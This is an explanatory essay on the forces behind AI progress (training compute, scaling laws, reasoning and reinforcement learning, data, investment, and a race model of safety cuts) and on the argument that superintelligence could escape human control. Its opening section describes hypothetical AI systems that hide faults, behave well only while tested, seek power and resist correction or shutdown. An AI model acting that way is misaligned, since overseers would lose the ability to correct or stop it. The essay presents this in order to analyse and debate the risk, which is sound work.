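# What Drives AI Progress, and Whether Superintelligence Poses Risks of a Different Kind

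## What is superintelligence, and what is the argument that it is dangerous?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the best people and organisations in nearly all cognitive domains, from science and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but several companies intend to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, lists Safe Superintelligence Inc., Meta and Alibaba among them. Many researchers think such a system would be dangerous in a way that existing AI is not, because people could lose the ability to correct it. Others think this argument rests on at least one false assumption.

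### How present systems work

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Developers train the network instead of writing rules for how to do each task. During pre-training, they feed it enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake (for a language model, typically a wrong guess about the next fragment of a word). Post-training then makes the network useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, and penalises the others. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety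 Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts.

An AI agent is a model plus the software that lets it act. The software gives the model a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and runs it through repeated rounds of planning and acting. An agent can book a flight, for example, where a chatbot would only answer a question about flights. The user sets the goal and may never look at the steps the agent takes to reach it.

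Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues goals they did not intend. "Goal" here describes behaviour, as when we say a chess program has the goal of winning, and does not imply feelings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a misconception that a misaligned system must be conscious to pose a threat. Training can produce complex strategic behaviour whether or not the system is conscious.

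### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, though the term has no settled definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats AGI as roughly human-level and reserves "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organisations of people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not really general either, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at research, planning, hacking and persuasion would raise the same concern about danger even if it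 failed a test of generality.

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought, wrongly, that one would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century. Most of the later debate is about whether anyone can satisfy the condition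 that the machine be docile.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its standard treatment in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One chapter, which the online reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises, divides superintelligence into three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system, gives a taste of this in a single field. It lays out computer chips in hours, a job that takes people weeks or months, as the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, notes.
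- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it does best on problems that split into parts. Companies and academic fields are weak versions. A million copies of one AGI, dividing a research programme among themselves, would be a strong one.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that no other animal can. In the board game Go, the champion Ke Jie described the program AlphaGo Master in these terms, and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

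Bostrom expected that any one of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. The division into forms also shows that the gap between AGI and superintelligence may be smaller than it sounds. Software is easy to copy, and electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, though whole systems would not necessarily think faster by anything close to that factor. Still, an AGI that ran at many times human speed in a very large number of copies could outdo any human organisation, even if it never had an idea that a human couldn't have.

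### How far present systems have come

AI is already superhuman in parts of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. An OpenAI system proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when something pushes on it, can break down after a finite time. Another AI run produced a proposed proof, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage. AI shows similar strength in software. It found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw could let a user with limited rights take over the machine.

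Elsewhere the record is uneven, or "jagged", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it. The report's evidence runs to December 2025, when leading models could answer graduate-level science questions but still struggled to count objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from a basic error partway through a long task. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models against ten components of human cognition and put GPT-4, from 2023, at 27 percent of the way to AGI and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst deficits. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so their particular weaknesses are poor evidence about the end of 2026. It is more informative that AI has not approached human ability evenly, because a system could then surpass people in the abilities that bear on control while still doing housework badly.

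### Why the danger would differ in kind

When a present system fails, somebody can usually notice and repair the fault. If a chatbot invents a court case, for example, a judge may spot it, and the developer can retrain the model or add a filter. The harm may be serious, but the chatbot does not try to prevent the repair. The worry about superintelligence is that a system might hide its faults or block attempts to change it or switch it off. Societies have made most technologies safe by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it, which works only if faults can still be fixed after release.

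So "different in kind" refers to whether people could still correct the problem, not to how many people it would harm. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI advice might kill as many people as a rogue system would. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes the related point that theories of governance assume, mostly without stating it, that those who govern and those they govern have comparable cognitive abilities. An auditor, for example, has to be able to follow the books. The paper argues that if this assumption fails, the core requirements of governance fail too. This conceptual argument identifies something that oversight needs, but leaves open whether AI will ever take it away.

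The feared outcome is usually called loss of control, a state in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. Definitions vary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people hand over control passively, without any AI system trying to take it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in the literature, even though California's Senate Bill 53 already lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should report.

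Misuse and ordinary malfunction are both different from loss of control. In misuse, an AI system helps a person who wants to do harm, and remains under that person's control. In an ordinary malfunction, a model makes a mistake, such as giving bad medical advice or writing faulty code, but does nothing to stop people from correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places loss of control under the broad heading of malfunctions, but adds that it would require much greater capabilities than present errors do, and that a system would have to use those capabilities to undermine oversight. In February 2026, the report judged that current systems lacked them.

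Nielsen thinks the emphasis on rogue systems is a mistake. He argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever uses it, above all the power to discover cheap and devastating weapons, and that people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly conclude they have nothing to fear. This is a good reason to worry about misuse as well, but it does not weaken the argument about control, which concerns what happens if nobody is directing the system.

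### The argument in five premises

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but most of them depend on five claims.

1. The forces that drive AI progress will carry it past human level. These are growing computing power, better algorithms and data, competition for money and power, and AI that does AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that computers rarely pause at human level once they can do a task. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
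2. Such a system may have goals that nobody intended. Training rewards what a system does, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour while training lasts. Developers see the behaviour and have to guess at the rest.
3. Most such goals favour gaining power and resisting correction. A system cannot finish what it is doing if somebody switches it off or rewrites its goals, and money and computing power help with almost any project. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. It requires no hostility: harm to people could be a by-product, for instance of a system's using resources that they need.
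4. People could not reliably detect or correct this in time. A system that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over, and its abilities might grow faster than the methods for checking it.
5. The system could prevail. If its aims and human aims came into conflict, its advantages in planning, persuasion and technical skill would outweigh the human advantages of numbers, physical presence and control over electricity and chips.

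The argument concludes that building superintelligence risks a permanent loss of human control over the future, with human extinction as the worst outcome. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a version in which Good's intelligence explosion is a separate step. The argument doesn't need this step, because slow progress past human level would also satisfy the first premise. However, a sudden jump would make the fourth premise more plausible by leaving less time for detection.

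The strength of the conclusion depends on how the premises are worded. The premise that a system "may have unintended goals" supports the conclusion that there is a risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds that a superintelligent system is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds one with methods like today's. Rendall and colleagues accept much of the same reasoning but think it uncertain whether the system's goals would conflict with human ones. The argument also assumes, though this isn't in the list, that somebody will deploy the system where it has, or can gain, enough access to do damage.

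### Which premises critics reject

The argument depends on all five premises, so a good reason to reject any one of them is a good reason to reject the argument. Other arguments may still lead to the same conclusion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who complain that readers treat the case for catastrophic risk as a single story, when it consists of many possible paths with different assumptions.

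Many people who expect AI to be economically important but not revolutionary doubt the first premise, that AI will pass human level. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "replacement doctrine". It holds that AI will take over many human tasks, that progress will be slower than enthusiasts predict, and that no radically new capability will upset the existing order. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes a narrower claim, that growth in AI capability would keep accelerating. If Thorstad is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely, but AI could still pass human level gradually.

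The second premise concerns unintended goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The investor Marc Andreessen sees a contradiction, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out in steps. The argument requires a machine clever enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or the blind following of a rule could derail it. This objection works against a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but not against the one Rendall and colleagues describe, which knows what people meant and pursues something else. Andreessen also complains that nobody can test the argument, and he is partly right. No experiment can now show whether a superintelligence would prevail, but experiments on existing models can show whether training produces unintended goals and whether models act differently when they are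 being tested.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disputes the third premise by denying that a superintelligent machine would have any intrinsic desire to preserve itself. But the premise is only that the machine would have a reason to preserve itself as a means to its other goals. The remaining question is whether AI systems will pursue goals persistently enough for that reason to matter.

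Even people who expect superintelligence soon disagree about the fourth premise, that humans could not detect or correct the problem in time. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country or company to build superintelligence will overpower its rivals. This assumes that the builders can keep the system under control. Other critics expect many opportunities to intervene before an AI system becomes dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

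Some sceptics doubt that the system could prevail, pointing to physical and military limits. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. His argument concerns one state using AI against another, so it applies only partly to a system that works through persuasion or access that people have already granted. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, also caution that it would not be omnipotent.

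One popular criticism, which doesn't dispute any of the five premises, is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy, and feeds the hype from which AI companies profit. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that such talk had caused the surge of investment in AI and found none. They suggest that the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm about extinction.

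## Which inputs have made AI systems more capable?

The argument's first premise is that AI progress will continue past human level. Whether it does depends partly on what has driven progress so far. Five technical inputs account for most of it: the computing power used to train a model, the computing power the model uses while it answers, better algorithms, better data, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Profit and rivalry lead companies to pay for these inputs, and AI systems now help improve them.

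The effects of the different inputs are hard to separate. A company that trains a larger model usually changes its data and algorithms at the same time, and the leading companies publish few details. Researchers know fairly well how fast computing power has grown, but their estimates of the other improvements differ by up to a factor of ten.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation for language models is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put the training compute of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta with 70 billion weights, at about 8 × 10^23 operations. Their figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is about 4 × 10^27, or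 5,000 times as many. The GPT-4.5 figure relies on outside estimates because OpenAI has not published the model's size.

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Most of the growth comes from spending. The cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying these growth factors (3.5 and 1.49) gives 5.2, close to the observed rate.

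More compute lets a developer train a larger network on more data. Researchers usually measure the benefit by the model's loss, which is a number for how badly it predicts the next token. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small models and fitted a law of this form:

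loss = 1.9 + a × C^(−0.093)

Here C is training compute and a is a constant. The 1.9 is a floor that more compute cannot lower, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, which leaves a gap of 1.0 above the floor. Ten times more compute multiplies that gap by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, so the loss falls to 2.71. Another tenfold increase brings it to 2.55. Each tenfold increase removes about 19 percent of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes about 1,700 times more compute.

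The answer depends heavily on the exponent. The study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, found an exponent of 0.154. At that value, ten times more compute removes 30 percent of the gap, and halving the gap takes only about 90 times more.

A small fall in loss can still mean a large gain on a test. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. After correction for guessing, a model that scores 50 percent would rise to about 69 percent with ten times more compute, and to 83 percent with a hundred times more. A model that starts at 10 percent would rise to about 20 percent with ten times more. This is a correlation across models from many companies, so it can't prove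 that compute caused the improvement. Controlled experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues, which vary only scale, make it much more likely that it did.

Developers no longer follow the best-known scaling laws. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens. Later researchers attributed the 2020 error partly to the small models in the experiments and partly to how the team counted weights. Developers now train on much more text than the 2022 rule recommends for a model of a given size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel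 and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, put the amount at up to 100 times what the rule recommends.

### Thinking longer, and learning from checkable answers

A model also uses compute each time it answers a question. Early chatbots began answering at once, but reasoning models first write out a long series of intermediate steps, in which they can abandon approaches that fail and try others. OpenAI released the first widely known examples, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, although each answer costs substantially more to produce. A summary in Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress* describes the gain on some tests as equal to that from the Transformer, the network design that almost all language models have used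 since about 2018.

Models learn to reason in this way largely through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a process in which a model generates its own attempts at a problem and learns from whether they succeed. If the task is to write software, for instance, the computer can run the code against a set of tests. The developer needs a large supply of problems, each with an automatic checker, and the compute to make many attempts at each, but nobody has to write out the solutions.

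GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how much post-training can matter. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because the company focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still far more capable, scoring 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

The index combines many tests because most tests of AI become too easy within months or a few years, so no single one can show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number. They assumed that a model scores about 50 percent when the two numbers are equal, and that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty. They then chose the numbers that best fitted 1,324 scores from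 179 models and 38 tests. Because many models took some of the same tests, the method can compare two models that have none in common. However, a single number hides specialisation. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test that involved images.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It also began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024. METR uses a separate set of tasks, so the speedup in both measures is unlikely to be an accident of how Epoch built its index. The faster pace has continued. GPT-5 scored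 150 on the index in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rate close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year.

The obvious explanation is reasoning and reinforcement learning, and Epoch notes that the timing roughly fits. The estimated change in the index came about five months before o1-preview, although the date can't be exact because so few models set records. Developers were also buying better data during the same period. GPT-5 is stronger evidence than the timing, because its capability rose while training compute fell.

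### How fast does software improve?

Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods that reach the same capability with less compute. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, software has improved threefold. Researchers often multiply this gain by the compute used in training and call the result effective compute. A model trained with this year's methods and 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 operations, the number last year's methods would have needed to match it.

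The most cited estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that efficiency improves about threefold a year. Chan and colleagues use a faster estimate from the work on the capabilities index, in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows by a factor of about 6.3 a year. Anson Ho, the first author of that work, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. His personal best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got a lower figure of about 2.5 a year. Tadepalli focused mostly on the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, because that determines how many AI researchers a company could run.

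If training compute grows fivefold a year, these estimates imply the following growth in effective compute.

| Source | Software progress per year | Effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 12.5 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 5 × 3 = 15 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 6.3 times | 5 × 6.3 = about 32 times |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10 times | 50 times |

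Under scaling laws, a 32-fold increase reduces loss only modestly more than a 15-fold increase does. With an exponent of 0.093, the reductions are about 28 percent and 22 percent of the loss above the floor. The difference matters more for cost. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a capability that takes $100 million of compute today would take about $11 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. If they fall 6.3-fold a year, it would take about $2.5 million, which many more organisations could afford.

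All of these estimates are uncertain. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it over time, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. Few models have both published compute figures and comparable scores, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply an absurd gain of 5^12 a year. The alternative is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and time, which requires assumptions that are partly false. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill showed that correcting this assumption might reduce the estimated rate by up to a factor of nine.

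Ho still thinks "several times a year" is about right, because different methods give similar estimates and individual comparisons support it. One compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a standard test of knowledge. From this, Ho estimates an improvement of two to five times a year.

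### Why multiplying can mislead

Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt that software progress is independent of compute growth. People usually assume it is when they multiply the two, as if software would keep improving threefold a year even if compute stopped growing.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. On small models, most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped. A modern Transformer measured 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that preceded it, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

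That is far less than the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the threefold estimate implies. Much of the missing gain depends on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times more compute to reach an easy target and 29 times more to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the Transformer's advantage is about 350-fold. The 2022 correction to the scaling laws multiplies the gain by another 3.7 and also matters more for bigger models. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

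The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose everyone had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and nobody had invented anything since, while compute kept growing. A researcher who compared each year's model with an LSTM would find that algorithms improved every year, because bigger models gain more from the switch. Using the 2018 Transformer as the baseline would show no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a similar contrast for mixture of experts, a later design that activates only part of the network for each token. Its apparent progress is about 63 percent a year against an LSTM and zero against an ordinary Transformer.

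So the 15-fold figure may fairly describe how far frontier models are ahead of old methods but still be a poor basis for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing, because some of the threefold gain would stop too.

This result has weaknesses too. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the figures for 2023 come from extending the curves across several powers of ten. A small error in the exponents would change the multipliers a lot, though Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho points out that models improved between early 2025 and early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that appear only at scale.

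Estimates of AI progress can also count the same improvement as both more compute and better software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60 percent of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore the rate to 60 percent. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, an analyst who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts the improvement twice.

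### How studies divide the credit

Mertens and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate scale from the other inputs. They collected scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and split the differences in MMLU-Pro scores into four parts: compute, progress shared by the whole field, the advantages of particular companies, and a remainder specific to each model.

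At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model in the earliest period studied, Llama 2, scored about 30 percent, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, scored about 85 percent. The extra compute alone was enough to account for the whole rise. Shared progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is roughly a factor of 3.5 per year, close to the older threefold estimate. But in the regression, the whole gain came before the middle of 2024, so the yearly rate is only a rough average.

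Company-specific efficiency, the "secret sauce" of the title, mattered mainly for smaller models. Some developers got up to 61 times more out of their compute than others. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally. The spread within companies is more surprising. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. If that is right, a company can get about 40 times more from its compute in one model than in another. Part of the spread probably arises because companies tune models for different purposes, and errors in the compute figures would also inflate it.

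The finding about the frontier is the most likely to be out of date. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these back, the frontier depended less on scale. The finding also relies on GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that GPT-5 soon surpassed with less compute. Studies that use other measures find a more even split between algorithmic progress and compute. Tadepalli uses an estimate that attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to algorithmic progress, with a plausible range of 31 to 71 percent, and the rest to compute.

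These studies mostly treat everything apart from compute as a single factor, usually called algorithmic progress, but much of it may be better data. Ho notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 (2019), so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. The models' data seem to differ enough to explain such a gain, but their designs don't. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often AI-generated text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments.

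Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Part of that reduction comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model.

Patel and Han tested the claim by training models on different combinations of published model-building recipes and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. The newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so a better recipe did not need a particular dataset to work.

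This is good evidence about small models, which is what Patel and Han trained, but it may overstate the role of data at the frontier. Small models have little capacity and suffer more from bad text. The tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple choice. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant, because much of it helped developers train very large models without training breaking down. That work lets developers use more compute, a benefit that can't be detected by measuring efficiency at a fixed small scale.

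OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. A recent open project called nanochat can train a model that matches it on one set of tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting that reduction into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering tuned to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they illustrate how data can be the largest single part of a big improvement without being most of it.

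More compute probably accounts for most of the improvement in frontier AI systems up to about 2024, with better data the next most important input. Reinforcement learning has probably contributed a larger share since then, though the public evidence is weakest for this period. Companies publish little about the compute they use in post-training, so outsiders cannot reliably measure how fast post-training methods are improving.

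### Chips, power and text

The computing power used in the largest training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year forever. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the runs' share of the world's new chips has to double every year. A share of 1 percent would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. Developers can delay this by training for longer, but training runs can already take three months or more.

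Power is a related limit. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest that Epoch knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest site would then have grown about 2.5 times in 14 months, while training compute would grow more than sixfold on its present trend. To stay on trend, developers would have to spread training over several sites or use a larger share of each site for it. Epoch nonetheless expects the trends in compute, cost and power to continue until 2030.

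If compute growth slows, Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow too, perhaps significantly. Gundlach and colleagues add that software progress would probably also slow, since much of it shows up only at larger scale. Both studies predate most of the evidence on reinforcement learning, which lets a developer improve a model without first training a bigger one.

Human-written text is the other scarce input. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Better filtering helps for a while, but Patel and Han note that a fixed stock can yield only so much. Developers' main response is to generate data with models, which can write new training text or attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from their successes. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic text works,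 which they call a crucial question. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined the strongest arguments that data shortages would prevent a rapid acceleration of AI progress, and concluded that shortages would slow it but not stop it.

Checkable tasks also remove a limit that human text might impose. A model that only imitates people learns from what people were able to write, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. A program that checks a proof or runs code can reward a solution that no person has found. This works best in mathematics and software, where checking is fast and cheap. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, a model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment, which may be expensive and give an ambiguous result.

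## Why do companies and governments keep pushing for more capable AI?

Companies pay for the computing power, data and engineering behind more capable AI because they expect large profits and fear falling behind their competitors. Governments encourage this work because they want economic growth and military strength, and because they worry about what a rival government would do with a better system.

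### Money

Training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run becomes a $4.3 billion one after three years, and even a profitable model may not earn enough to pay for the next. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and earns $2 billion from it after running costs. The next model costs $3.5 billion, so the developer has to find another $1.5 billion. Investors will provide the money only if they expect the new model to earn much more than the old one, which usually means expecting it to do more. Rendall and colleagues note that improvements in AI in turn raise investment in both AI companies and the specialised chips they use.

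Investors can hope for a very large return. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A company that earned even a small share of the income from such a boom could recover almost any training costs.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in the same shares. These figures are rough because there is no exact test for whether a share price depends on AI. They still suggest why a slowdown would be unpopular well outside the AI companies, because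 many households would lose money if investors came to expect one.

Governments are also customers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military use of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, they gradually reversed those bans and began seeking defence partnerships.

### How a race erodes safety

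The profit motive explains why companies build AI, but not why they would take risks they themselves consider too high. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an explanation using a simple mathematical model.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

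A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers, A and B, don't know how capable either of them is, and μ and e both equal 1. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If A alone lowers its safety to 0.8, it gains a head start that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent. When A wins, its AI works 80 percent of the time, so A's expected payoff rises to 0.54, while B's falls to 0.32. The table shows A's payoff first in each cell.

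| | B chooses 1.0 | B chooses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1.0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| A chooses 0.8 | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A gets more by cutting safety whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But when both cut, each gets 0.40 instead of the 0.50 they would get if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The cutting also doesn't stop at 0.8, because from there each developer would gain by cutting a little more.

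To find where the cutting stops, compare the gain from a very small cut, ε, with the cost. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But with n teams, the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. In the example it gives 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if the teams could trust each other to be safe.

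The result depends strongly on enmity. If enmity (e) is 0.5, the formula gives total safety. A developer that stays fully safe can expect a payoff of 0.75, because it gets something from a rival's success. If it cuts its safety level to 0.8 while its rival stays fully safe, it can expect only about 0.70. More competitors increase the danger. Five developers at full enmity would choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

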